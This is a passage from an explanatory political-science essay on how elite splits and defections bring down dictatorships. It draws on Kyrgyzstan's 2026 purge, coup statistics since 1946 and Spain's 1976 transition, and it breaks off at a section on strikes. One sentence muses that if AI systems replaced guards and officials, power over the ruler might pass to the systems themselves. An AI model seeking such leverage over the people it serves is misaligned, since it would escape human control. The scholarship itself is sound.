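# Elite splits and defections as the trigger of authoritarian breakdown

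## What an elite split is and why it can end a regime

Authoritarian rulers need officers to command troops, officials to run ministries and party organizers to win elections. Political scientists have long argued that authoritarian regimes rarely fall until some of these people turn against the ruler or stop obeying him. An elite split is a division among them, open or hidden, over who should rule or how. A regime can also survive a split, as Kyrgyzstan's did in February 2026.

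Sadyr Japarov and Kamchybek Tashiyev came to dominate Kyrgyzstan after protests over a disputed parliamentary election drove out the president in October 2020. Japarov took the presidency and put Tashiyev, an old friend, in charge of the security service, the State Committee for National Security. According to Global Voices' *Friends no more*, the two informally agreed to share power and spheres of influence. On 9 February 2026, a group of 75 people, including former senior officials, published a letter asking for an early presidential election. They argued that a new vote would settle which term limit applied to Japarov, because he had won office in January 2021 under a constitution that allowed a single six-year term, and voters had approved a new one that April that allowed two five-year terms. Pannier (2026), in *Kyrgyz Court Convicts Former Security Chief Tashiyev, Parliamentary Speaker,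 and Six Others*, reports that Japarov saw the letter as an attempt to oust him. He dismissed Tashiyev on 10 February, while Tashiyev was in Germany for medical care and the speaker of parliament was in Turkey.

The purge that followed removed Tashiyev's deputies first, then the heads of the service's two biggest regional departments, then ministers and mayors. By mid-March eight members of parliament linked to him had given up their seats. Japarov took the border guards and the protection of senior officials away from the security service and brought the rest under his own control. By September parliament had approved the third security chief in under seven months, as The Times of Central Asia's *Maksat Asanaliyev Approved as Kyrgyzstan Security Service Chief* (2026) reported. In November Japarov filed to run again in the January 2027 election, and the analysts cited in The Straits Times'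 *Kyrgyz strongman Japarov bids for second term as president* (2026) saw no serious rival.

It is hard to tell how far Tashiyev had broken with Japarov. People close to Tashiyev told RFE/RL that the dismissal came as a complete surprise (*Kyrgyz President Reshuffles National Security Leadership Amid Political Tensions*), but Global Voices thinks it unlikely that anyone else would have dared to organize the letter. In July a district court convicted Tashiyev and seven others of preparing to seize power by force, and gave them four-year sentences that it converted to probation. In September an appeal court threw out that charge and instead convicted all eight of obstructing electoral rights, because the letter had called for an early election (Vecherniy Bishkek, *Бишкекский горсуд огласил новый вердикт экс-главе ГКНБ Ташиеву*). These verdicts are weak evidence of a plot, since Japarov had just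 purged the prosecutor's office. Japarov said he wanted to prevent divisions, "including among state institutions" (quoted in Aigyrov 2026, *President explains dismissal of SCNS Chairman, citing importance of state unity*), which would mean that he moved against a split before it could become a revolt.

### The terms

The ruling coalition consists of the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power: commanders, security chiefs, party leaders and major business owners. Its members are insiders, or the elite. According to Boix and Svolik (2009), most dictators lack the resources to govern alone, so they promise a share of power to a set of notables. The coalition is never quite safe because nobody stands above the parties to enforce that promise. An authority able to do so would limit the power that the ruler and his allies want to keep for themselves. The bargain holds because the allies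 can threaten to rebel if the ruler cheats. Tashiyev had an understanding of this kind with Japarov, and on 10 February he had no court or party congress to appeal to.

Insiders and armed units defect when they act on their disagreement by joining the opposition, refusing orders or leaving. Officers who despise the president but still carry out his orders are part of a split, though they have not defected. A coup is an illegal attempt by members of the state's own forces or elite to remove the ruler, whether or not it succeeds.

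An elite split can lead to leader exit, regime breakdown or democratization. Leader exit is a ruler's departure, whether or not the regime survives. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out, and the Communist Party governed for another 27 years. Regime breakdown is the end of the ruling group and the rules by which it governed, whatever replaces them. Iran's monarchy broke down in 1979, and an Islamic republic took its place. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, reserves the narrower term democratization for movement toward a regime with competitive elections, broad adult citizenship and guaranteed civil liberties. Argentina reached such a regime in 1983, after its generals had lost a war. Mainwaring distinguishes democratization from liberalization, in which an authoritarian government eases repression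 but stays in power.

Khrushchev's fall is good evidence that insiders can remove a ruler, but not that they can end a regime. Anyone who confuses the two will overestimate what insiders do.

### What insiders supply, and the leverage it gives them

A ruler gets at least five things from his coalition. The first is force, meaning people who will arrest, guard and if necessary shoot. The second is administration, since he needs officials to collect taxes, pay salaries and issue permits. Insiders also tell him what the population and other insiders are planning. They run the organizations, above all parties and patronage networks, that turn out voters and settle quarrels over jobs. Finally, they lend public credibility, because a respected general or minister who stands beside the president shows everyone else that insiders expect the government to last.

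Tashiyev supplied several of these at once. His service killed a leading organized-crime figure in a 2023 operation and reported recovering over 352 billion soms, roughly four billion dollars, for the state in five years. Some of it came from businessmen and politicians whom the service accused of corruption and released without trial once they had paid. His position gave him money, files and armed subordinates, and RFE/RL's analysts thought his informal power base had at times rivaled the president's.

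The political scientist Milan Svolik divides the conflicts of dictatorship into two problems. In the problem of authoritarian control, the ruler and his allies face the population they exclude from power. In the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, the ruler faces the allies themselves. A ruler who solves the first problem by force makes the second worse.

A ruler who faces little mass opposition can leave repression to the police and keep the army small, poor and out of politics. If opposition grows beyond what the police can control, he has to turn to soldiers, who need weapons, money and an organization of their own, all of which they can also use against him. Because he has no substitute for them when he needs them most, they can demand more, first budgets and immunity and later a say in policy. At the extreme, they can decide that he is not worth defending. The Romanian army abandoned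 Nicolae Ceaușescu in this way in December 1989. He ordered his forces to disperse a crowd in Bucharest, protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the population, and within three days he was under arrest.

On this account, discontented insiders have leverage only if they are hard to replace. Japarov still needed a security service, but he could replace its chief, Tashiyev. One of Tashiyev's own deputies took over his post on the day of the dismissal, and there is no report of any unit acting on Tashiyev's behalf.

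The general problem is the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. If he weakens it to protect himself from it, he has less protection against everyone else. Japarov's transfer of the bodyguards from the security service to his own office makes sense as a response, but it only changes which armed men he has to trust. All of this assumes that the guards, officials and informants are people. If AI systems did their work, it is an open question whether the ruler would escape the leverage of insiders or just give that leverage to engineers, suppliers, foreign patrons or the systems themselves.

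### The thesis of 1986

Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, and his American colleague Philippe Schmitter made the best-known statement of the view that transitions start with regime insiders. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), they assert that the beginning of every transition is "the consequence—direct or indirect—of important divisions" among the people who run the old regime, mainly between hard-liners and soft-liners.

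Hard-liners believe that authoritarian rule can and should go on indefinitely. O'Donnell and Schmitter, quoted in Biekart's *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (2015), observe that in a regime's first phase soft-liners may be impossible to tell apart from hard-liners, and equally willing to use repression. The soft-liners are those who come to think that the regime will sooner or later need elections of some sort to justify itself, and that the elections will convince nobody unless it grants certain freedoms first. Mainwaring finds few true democrats among the people who began such political openings. Most wanted a limited competition that they expected to win, and they could misjudge it badly. In the early 1970s, General Alejandro Lanusse of Argentina ended up conceding nearly everything he had set out to block.

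The thesis concerns how transitions begin, so crowds, parties and foreign governments may still decide how they end. Under the thesis, a split is necessary but may not be enough, so Kyrgyzstan in 2026 does not count against it. The words "or indirect" also make it very broad. If strikes frighten a general, who then quarrels with the president, the transition still counts as beginning with a division inside the regime, though a historian might reasonably say that it began with the strikes.

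O'Donnell and Schmitter's starting point also poses a problem. As Mainwaring quotes them, their inquiry begins when authoritarian rulers announce that they will significantly extend individual and group rights, and people believe them. Such an announcement comes from regime insiders. Rulers overthrown by an invading army or by rebels may never make one, so the definition favors cases that fit the thesis.

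The evidence was also modest, hence the "tentative conclusions" in the subtitle. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that the two had almost no literature to draw on and mostly "ransacked" case studies by other members of their project. Those cases came from Southern Europe and Latin America, where the dictatorships were often military and the generals could often give up power and return to the barracks. Few scholars challenged the thesis until the early 1990s, when those with cases from other regions began to object.

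Mainwaring accepted the core of the argument, since he found it hard to imagine a regime change when the ruling coalition was wholly united in wanting to stay in power, but he questioned its account of sequence and motive. Some soft-liners take that position because of what the opposition is doing. The first split may also be about something other than freedom. Nationalists in a junta may fight free-marketeers over trade policy while both are content with dictatorship, and opponents outside the regime may use the opening to mobilize. In Argentina between 1969 and 1973, he argues, a faction in favour of liberalization appeared only after the regime had begun to erode. If he is right, looking for reformers at the top will miss many important splits.

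### When a split becomes dangerous

None of this explains why insiders who have grumbled for years act in a particular week. Adam Przeworski, a Polish-American political scientist who contributed to the same project, answered with a model of expectations. Suppose, for example, that a move against the existing order succeeds if at least five members of the ruling bloc join it. An insider who moves with fewer than four others can expect prison or worse. If four or more join him, he shares the reward. If he stays put and the move fails, he keeps what he has, but if five or more others move without him, he is among the losers. Both choices are risky, and the better one depends almost entirely on what he expects the others to do.

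Insiders' behaviour can therefore change suddenly even when their interests stay the same. Przeworski concluded that many supposed causes of a regime's fall work as signals. The approaching death of a founding leader, an economic crisis, mass unrest or foreign pressure each give every insider reason to think that somebody is about to break with the regime, and a rumour may have the same effect. In this model, even a loss of legitimacy matters only once it is visible enough to change what insiders expect one another to do.

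He placed the first critical threshold at the point where a group within the ruling bloc seeks support from forces the regime had shut out of politics. Until then the ruler can settle the quarrel privately by dismissing people, but afterwards the dissenters have allies he does not control. An open letter calling for an early election is at least a step in that direction, if insiders were behind it. Japarov responded within a day, and the purge removed many of the people who might have made up Tashiyev's five.

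### Four routes

Insiders who do act have four main ways of bringing a ruler or a regime down, and each withholds something different.

In a coup, defectors turn the state's force on the ruler. Middle-ranking officers did this in Portugal in April 1974 and ended a dictatorship more than four decades old. Refusing orders takes less coordination. The Romanian soldiers only had to stop firing; they did not have to agree on a successor or even speak to one another beforehand. In a negotiated opening, soft-liners bargain with the opposition over new rules, often believing they will do well under those rules. Poland's Communist leaders agreed to partly free elections in 1989 and lost badly. A decade earlier, reformers in Spain had used the dictatorship's own laws to replace it.

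The last route, joining an opposition party, is open only where the regime holds multiparty elections. In Kenya in 2002, President Daniel arap Moi passed over senior colleagues when he chose a successor. Several of them left the party that had governed since independence, took their followers to the opposition, and helped it win that December. Their departure deprived the ruling party of organization and credibility without requiring anyone to disobey an order.

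Ruling parties exist partly to keep insiders from defecting. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that factions inside a party regime do better united than divided, which would make such regimes more resistant to splits than military or personal ones. Beatriz Magaloni, in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, objects that this argument does not explain how a dictator keeps strong rivals from emerging within the party, or why some single-party regimes fall to palace coups. Brownlee, who compared Egypt, Iran, Malaysia and the Philippines in *Authoritarianism in an Age of Democratization*, adds that an opposition that cannot win insider allies stays weak, which gives insiders another reason not to defect.

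Kyrgyzstan has no ruling party of that strength, and in February one of Tashiyev's allies suggested that he might run against Japarov. 24.kg's *Sadyr Japarov files to run for President of Kyrgyzstan* (2026) lists the six people who had applied by 10 November, three days before nominations closed, and Tashiyev was not among them.

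## How dictators have lost power since 1946

The best-known evidence that insiders threaten dictators more than popular uprisings do comes from *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012). Svolik found that insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, more than six times as many as popular uprisings did.

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share of the 303 (rounded) |
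|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination outside a coup or uprising | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik reached 303 by leaving out rulers who died of natural causes or left by a constitutional route, such as an election, a vote of the ruling body or hereditary succession. He assigned each remaining exit one cause. He defines insiders as members of the government, the military and the security forces, and he calls their removal of a ruler a coup whether or not soldiers took part, which is broader than ordinary usage. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *How Dictatorships Work* uses the word only when members of the regime's own military overthrow the leader.

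The 68 percent figure could be too high or too low, because it is hard to assign each exit a single cause and to decide which exits were constitutional. There is a decent case that Ceaușescu lost power to the crowds, and another that he lost it to the army that stopped shooting at them. Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out, and if that vote counts as constitutional, the table leaves out one of the plainest examples of insiders removing a ruler.

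Svolik's count also gives every ruler the same weight, however briefly he ruled. A country whose officers overthrew one another four times in a decade adds four removals by insiders, while Fidel Castro's half-century in Cuba adds none. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) reports that the median dictator in the same data lasted three and a half years, and only about one in ten lasted twenty. The table is therefore a good guide to what happened to the typical dictator, who was insecure and did not last, but a worse guide to what would bring down an entrenched one.

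### Which exits to count

The 303 are only the rulers who lost power irregularly. According to McGovern, they make up roughly two-thirds of all the dictators in Svolik's data. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303, or something like 45 percent of all the dictators in the data.

Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find a still lower share, with coups accounting for about one-third of all leader exits in dictatorships, including deaths in office, arranged successions and other regular departures. Coups are still the most common type of exit, as Zhu notes in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (2024). Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap between 45 percent and one-third, since Svolik also counts removals in which no soldier took part as coups.

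Zhu also gives figures for leaders in all countries, including democracies, and the share removed by coups depends heavily on the denominator. Coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders who left office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, or 66 percent. Those 246 were about 14 percent of the roughly 1,780 leaders in the same tally. The number of irregular exits is also uncertain. Zhu's numbers come from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, but *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses the same dataset for the same years, gives only about 145.

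Insiders remove most of the dictators who are forced out, but most dictators do not fall to a coup. Specialists can confuse these two points. In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth write that an overwhelming majority of authoritarian leaders lose power through coups, and in the next sentence they give Frantz and Stein's figure of one-third.

### Rulers and regimes

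Unlike the counts above, which are of rulers, *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) counts regimes. It defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who has a say in choosing leaders and policies. It lists 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It records a regime as ended when someone outside the incumbent's camp wins a competitive election and takes office, or when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion puts a government with different rules in power. A ruling group can also end its own regime by changing the rules enough that leaders can come from a different group.

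On this measure, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The average dictator lasted about seven years before being ousted, and the average regime lasted about twice as long.

Some coups change only the leader, while others change the regime. Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader when one general on a military council replaces another, and a new regime when the new rulers draw their support from different regions, religions or ethnic groups. They record a new regime in Burkina Faso, for example, when a faction under Captain Thomas Sankara took over from Colonel Saye Zerbo's government. Kim and Sudduth apply this distinction to 310 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. In 117 of them (38 percent),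 the plotters wanted to replace only the ruler, and in the other 193 they wanted to replace the ruling group as well. These figures include failed attempts, so they are better evidence of plotters' aims than of the results.

Kim and Sudduth argue that members of the ruling coalition usually lead the coup attempts that aim to replace only the ruler, because they want to keep the regime and their own place in it. Attempts to overthrow the whole regime usually come from officers and officials who hold state posts but have no say in who leads. Parties and legislatures give coalition members a way to restrain the ruler without violence. They are associated with fewer coup attempts against the ruler alone, but have no significant association with attempts to overthrow the regime.

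This limits what we can conclude from Svolik's count of 205 dictators removed by insiders. Svolik would count a captain who storms the palace with his company as an insider because he belongs to the armed forces, even if he has no say in any decision. The captain has defected, but the ruling coalition may have been united until he arrived. If most coup attempts come from people like him, divided coalitions brought down fewer than 205 dictators, though we can't tell from these counts how many fewer.

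How often a regime falls with its ruler depends on the type of regime. Leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5 percent of monarchs lose power in any year, while about 2 percent of monarchies end. In military dictatorships, the yearly rate is 16 to 20 percent for leaders and about 13 percent for regimes. The two rates are much closer in what Geddes and colleagues call personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments. Insiders who oust him usually lose the regime too, which gives them a reason to tolerate him.

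Geddes and colleagues also compare how regimes ended. They treat elections and rule changes made by insiders as uncoerced endings, and nearly three-quarters of these led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five endings by coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion. They do not control for other differences between the countries, so peaceful endings may make democracy more likely, or countries already suited to democracy may find it easier to end a regime peacefully.

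*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) draws the boundaries between regimes more finely, listing more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016. For the countries and years both datasets cover, it has 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues have 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, but Djuve and colleagues split it at the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup against Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq, after which the Shah ruled in person.

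Even with this finer division, coups and changes guided by incumbents are the two most common ways for a regime to end. Both come from inside the state, so the evidence that insiders end regimes is not limited to the decades after 1945. But incumbent-guided change includes presidents who rewrite the rules to stay in office, and a president can do that with the full support of his coalition.

### Coups since the end of the Cold War

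Coup attempts have become less common and less successful, which GZERO Media attributes partly to the superpowers' loss of interest in backing military takeovers after the Cold War. The mix of regimes also changed. Military dictatorships, whose leaders fall most often, peaked at the height of the Cold War and declined from the 1980s, while personalist dictatorships became more common. Fewer juntas means fewer occasions for one general to overthrow another, so some of the decline in coups would have happened even if officers had become no more obedient.

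Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *How Autocracies Fall* (2014) that mass revolts had unseated a growing share of dictators since the Cold War, most visibly in the Arab uprisings of 2011. The evidence on elections is less direct. Autocratic breakdowns have led to democracy more often since 1990 than before, and based on the two decades after 1990, Geddes and colleagues expected about two in three breakdowns of dominant-party regimes to lead to democracy. Because democracy mostly follows when regimes end without coercion, election defeats have probably become more common too.

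The usual source for an up-to-date count of coups is the list that Powell and Thyne (2011) began in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and still maintain. They include only attempts made in the open, and count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* takes 245 successful coups from this list for 1950 to 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 attempts since 1950, failed and successful, so about half have succeeded. Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the list, so any total for late 2026 is provisional.

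The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list, with 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Five extra years cannot explain nearly twice as many successes. The Cline Center most likely counts a wider range of events as coups, so a trend drawn from both lists would be meaningless.

These totals all combine coups against dictators with coups against elected governments, but only coups against dictators are relevant to the thesis about authoritarian breakdown. Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. The recent wave looks different. Soldiers took power eleven times between August 2020 and the end of 2025. This count excludes Chad, where a general succeeded his late father in 2021 without overthrowing anyone.

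Four of the eleven coups overthrew governments that had won reasonably competitive elections, in Mali in 2020, Myanmar in 2021, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023. Later in 2021, soldiers in Mali and Sudan removed unelected transitional governments. The 2025 coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau are hard to classify because the countries' presidents had won disputed elections.

That leaves three clear cases of an autocrat overthrown by his own forces. Alpha Condé of Guinea had changed the constitution to run for a third term, and the commander of his special forces arrested him in September 2021. Paul-Henri Damiba of Burkina Faso had himself seized power only eight months before a captain removed him in September 2022. In Gabon, the head of the Republican Guard overthrew Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for 56 years, in August 2023. The falls of Condé and Bongo illustrate the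 guardianship dilemma. But these are only three cases out of eleven, and the return of coups after 2020 has involved weak elected governments at least as much as dictators.

### Whether the split comes first

The counts show that insiders often remove dictators, but not whether those insiders had fallen out beforehand. An officer who arrests the president in the tenth week of a general strike is counted in the same category as one who has plotted for a year. O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim is about whether the split came first.

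In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) thought that elite splits explained the breakdown of military regimes in Latin America and Greece, but not most of the African and post-Soviet cases. Using data on 163 authoritarian regimes, she argued that the difference depends on what the members of each regime want. Most professional officers care more about keeping the armed forces united than about staying in government, so when they disagree badly enough, they would rather return to the barracks together than fight one another. Factions in a party regime gain more from staying united. The clique around a personal ruler does too, unless the economy collapses and he can no longer pay for loyalty. If Geddes is right, the thesis that elite splits trigger breakdown describes only military regimes.

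In *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997), Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle compared 42 sub-Saharan countries. They traced protests in the early 1990s, the concessions rulers made and whether elections followed. Transitions started from below more often than from above, and rulers resisted any opening for as long as they could. Bratton and van de Walle found none of the pacts between elites that had eased transitions in Latin America and Southern Europe. By their count, 16 of the 42 countries had become democracies by the end of 1994.

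In 1989, students and civil servants in Benin went on strike over unpaid grants and salaries. President Mathieu Kérékou, whose government had run out of money, agreed to hold a national conference, the first of several in Africa. The conference declared itself sovereign when it met in February 1990, and Kérékou lost the presidential election a year later.

Bratton and van de Walle argued that in regimes that ran on personal patronage, members of the elite fell out over access to jobs and money, and the losers joined the protesters. The elite often split, but the split tended to follow the protests. Unlike soft-liners who decide that the regime must open up, the people who broke away wanted a share of the spoils more than they wanted reform.

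In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman read the histories of transitions between 1980 and 2000 to see how often conflict between rich and poor drove them. They counted cases in which disadvantaged groups, or unions and parties acting for them, threatened the rulers' hold on office by mobilizing over redistribution. Just over half of the transitions qualified. The others had various causes, including foreign pressure and rivalry within the elite.

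Geddes and colleagues point out that this kind of coding requires judgment about a complicated record, and two careful readers might well disagree about a given country. Also, because strikers threaten a dictator largely by making his generals wonder whether he is worth defending, a transition can pass Haggard and Kaufman's test and still have depended on a split. Their result therefore weakens the claim that splits start transitions, but it does not show that transitions happen without splits.

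Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined the history of every democratization since 1800 to see whether the incumbents had meant to give up power. In up to a third of the cases, they may have chosen to share or surrender it. In about two-thirds, they were trying to keep it but made mistakes. They called elections they expected to win, started wars and lost them, ignored unrest until it was too late, began small reforms they could not control, or picked a successor who turned out to be a democrat.

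Of these three studies, Treisman's is the hardest to reconcile with the thesis, because a united leadership can misjudge an election. It is also the most vulnerable to hindsight bias, since nearly any decision that ended badly for a ruler can look like a mistake afterwards. A breakdown can involve both a mistake and a split. Argentina's generals blundered into war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the armed services turned on one another after the defeat.

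All three studies cover transitions toward democracy, which make up fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies. The removals Svolik studied were mostly coups, few of which led to democracy. The two literatures' findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Insiders have been the main danger to dictators, while popular pressure and miscalculation have mattered more to whether democracy followed.

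### What would count against the thesis

Defenders of the thesis can easily reply to these studies that nearly every case involved a split, because somebody close to the ruler stopped supporting him.

A dictator whom every commander, minister and guard still obeys can lose power to a foreign army, a stronger rebel force, death, or an election result that he decides to accept. In all other cases, somebody must have stopped obeying him by the time he leaves. If any defection counts as a split, the thesis that elite splits trigger authoritarian breakdown is true by definition in those cases, and none of them could be evidence against it. The thesis then could not explain why one regime fell and another did not.

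Mali in 1991 is a good test of the thesis that elite splits trigger authoritarian breakdown. Students and trade unionists had been demonstrating against President Moussa Traoré since the start of the year. On 22 March soldiers fired on crowds in Bamako, the capital, and four days later Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested Traoré. Touré handed over to an elected president in 1992. Traoré's fall is a removal by insiders under Svolik's definition, and a transition that began with protest in Bratton and van de Walle's account. Both descriptions are accurate, so supporting the thesis requires evidence that officers had turned against Traoré before the shooting, and preferably before the demonstrations.

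To test whether an elite split triggered a breakdown, a researcher would first list the people whose support the ruler needed, without looking at who later abandoned him. She would then search for acts that show a break, such as a refused order, a resignation in protest, an open letter or an approach to the opposition. The record of those acts should predate the event that a rival account treats as the cause. In Tunisia, the protests began on 17 December 2010, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. If his generals first hesitated on 13 January, the split was a result of the protests, but if they had already been sounding out the opposition in November, that would support the thesis that the split triggered his fall.

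Memoirs are poor evidence here because officials who outlive a dictatorship have reason to claim they doubted it earlier than they did. Minutes, diplomatic cables and newspapers from the time are better. Exact dates also matter, and Geddes and colleagues recorded the day each regime ended partly so that other scholars could establish the order of coups, protests and leadership changes.

The test also has to include regimes that survived. If ministers resign and generals quarrel just as often in years without a breakdown, a quarrel before a breakdown is weak evidence that it was the trigger. Kyrgyzstan's open letter of February 2026 would count as a break that the regime survived. A regime that fell with no visible break among its insiders in, say, the preceding year would count against the thesis.

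Purges are hard to interpret as evidence of elite splits, because a purge may mean either that the coalition is dividing or that the ruler has just made a division harmless. They are convenient to track, since cabinet membership is usually public whether or not the regime falls, and McGovern used yearly cabinet turnover to identify dictators who purged heavily. McGovern argues that purges raise the risk of a coup at first and lower it later for rulers who survive the early danger, so a purge could point to either breakdown or a long reign.

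Hidden splits are even harder to identify. In Przeworski's account, insiders keep their doubts to themselves until they expect others to act, so a lack of evidence before a regime falls may only mean that they were careful. Archives also open mainly in countries where the regime has fallen, so historians will find quarrels there that nobody has yet had the chance to look for in surviving regimes.

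## Spain 1976 and Hungary 2026, two regimes ended by insiders through legal means

In November 1976 Spain's parliament, which Francisco Franco had created, voted to replace itself with an elected one. In April 2026 Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary for 16 years, lost an election to a man who had left his party two years earlier. No army unit changed sides in either country. The main steps in both cases were public and have exact dates, so we can ask whether insiders acted before outside pressure or in response to it.

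### Spain after Franco

Franco had been head of state since 1939 when he died on 20 November 1975. According to Sánchez Navarro (1990), in *La transición política en las Cortes de Franco*, Franco was convinced that he had settled everything for after his death. His chosen successor, Juan Carlos, became king on 22 November, and Franco's political testament asked his followers to be as loyal to the new king as they had been to him.

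The Cortes, Spain's parliament, had 531 members, few of whom owed their seats to ordinary voters. Most were appointed, sat by right of another office, or represented the official unions, the town councils or the Movimiento, the only legal political organization. Franco had governed under quasi-constitutional statutes called the Fundamental Laws, and amending one required the consent of the Cortes and a referendum. Anyone who wanted to end the dictatorship legally therefore needed the votes of people who stood to lose from the change.

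The king at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, whose government offered a narrow reform. In June 1976 the Cortes agreed to allow political associations but balked at changing the criminal code so that Spaniards could legally join one. Arias resigned at the king's request on 1 July. His replacement, Adolfo Suárez, was a 43-year-old who had made his career inside the regime and had been the minister in charge of the Movimiento.

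The Law for Political Reform, which Suárez presented in September, was very short. It declared that sovereignty belonged to the people, set up two chambers elected by universal suffrage (with some senators chosen by the king), and let the new parliament rewrite the constitution. Ministers had learned from votes on earlier bills how much resistance to expect, so they confined the text almost entirely to the make-up of the next Cortes. It legalized no party and repealed none of Franco's laws by name. A final clause, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 2636/1976* (1976), gave it the rank of a Fundamental Law. Ministers could therefore present it to Francoists as another law of the kind Franco had made, and to everyone else as a way to end his regime.

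### Why the Cortes agreed

The Cortes voted on 18 November, two days short of a year after Franco's death. The official record, Cortes Españolas (1976), gives 425 votes in favor, 59 against and 13 abstentions. Contreras's press report on the session, *Victoria de la democracia*, adds that 34 members were absent and that abstaining amounted to voting no, because the bill needed a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds of the full membership would have been 354 votes, 71 fewer than the government received. Several histories repeat a story that ministers sent some likely opponents on an official trip to the Caribbean that week. It may well be true, but the absences did not change the result.

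The government made its plainest concession on the allocation of seats. Alianza Popular, a new party led by former Franco ministers, feared that proportional representation would favor the left and the cities. Its spokesman in the debate, Cruz Martínez Esteruelas, insisted on changes, and the government agreed to adjust the proportional system to give rural Spain more weight. The Cortes passed his amendment with two votes against and 57 abstentions, then moved directly to the bill.

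Members also had some reason to expect a future in politics or in the state. The king would appoint up to one senator for every five elected. A man with a local following could also stand for election, with his contacts intact, against parties that had only just emerged from hiding. The government proposed no trials and no purge, and when it dissolved the Movimiento in April 1977, it moved the organization's staff into the civil service. A provincial official in his fifties may have cared more about his salary and pension than about any clause on sovereignty.

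Parliamentary procedure also helped the reform pass. The president of the Cortes, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, had been the king's tutor and had made a fast track available for urgent bills. The parliamentary bulletin of 21 October 1976 printed the reform bill together with a change to the rules for that fast track, which spared the bill a long committee stage where opponents could have weakened it. The final vote was by roll call, so each member had to state his vote in front of the government and his colleagues. According to teaching material from UC3M, a university in Madrid, most historians credit Fernández-Miranda's skill and the speeches of two members who defended the text. One of them, Miguel Primo de Rivera, was a nephew of the founder of the Falange, the Spanish fascist party, so his support made it hard to call the bill treason.

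Nobody can say how much each of these reasons counted, and members who later explained their votes had a strong incentive to say they had acted out of support for democracy. The size of the majority suggests that members voted partly on how they expected others to vote, as in Przeworski's model. Once most members thought the bill would pass, anyone who voted no would lose the government's goodwill without stopping the bill.

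"Defection" is an odd term for this vote, because the 425 who voted yes were following the king and his prime minister. The people at the top of the regime had decided to end it and took most of the coalition with them, whereas in a defection the coalition turns on its ruler. The elite had still split, since the 59 who voted no were hard-liners who openly disagreed with the government.

### The army and the Communists

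The army could have stopped the reform. Suárez met the senior commanders on 8 September 1976, before he made the bill public, and they came away believing that he would not legalize the Communist Party, their enemy in the civil war of 1936–1939. He later maintained that he had ruled out legalization only under the party's existing statutes. Later that month General Fernando de Santiago, the deputy prime minister responsible for defense, left the government over its plans to legalize trade unions. Suárez replaced him with General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, who favored reform and began reassigning the important commands.

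In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a labor lawyers' office in Madrid, and the Communists responded with a large, orderly funeral march. Suárez legalized the Communist Party on 9 April, the Saturday before Easter, when much of Madrid was away. The navy minister resigned, and no serving admiral would replace him. The army's senior council said the decision had caused general revulsion but accepted it as an accomplished fact. Within days the Communists recognized the monarchy and the national flag.

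The officers obeyed in large part because the change was made legally. Franco had named the king, their commander-in-chief, as his successor and had asked them in his testament to be loyal to him, and Franco's Cortes had consented to every step. An officer who wanted to rebel in Franco's name would have had to defy Franco's successor and break Franco's laws. Their obedience held until February 1981, when a lieutenant colonel seized the lower chamber with some 200 civil guards. The king ordered the army to stay loyal, and the coup attempt collapsed overnight.

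Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, won about 34 percent of the vote and 166 of the 350 seats in the lower chamber in the election of 15 June 1977. The Socialists won 118 seats and the Communists 20. Alianza Popular had bargained hard over the electoral system but won only 16.

### The strikes of 1976

This is the insiders' account, which centers on a clever king, a clever lawyer and a persuasive prime minister. Two American political scientists have objected that it leaves out most of the Spanish population.

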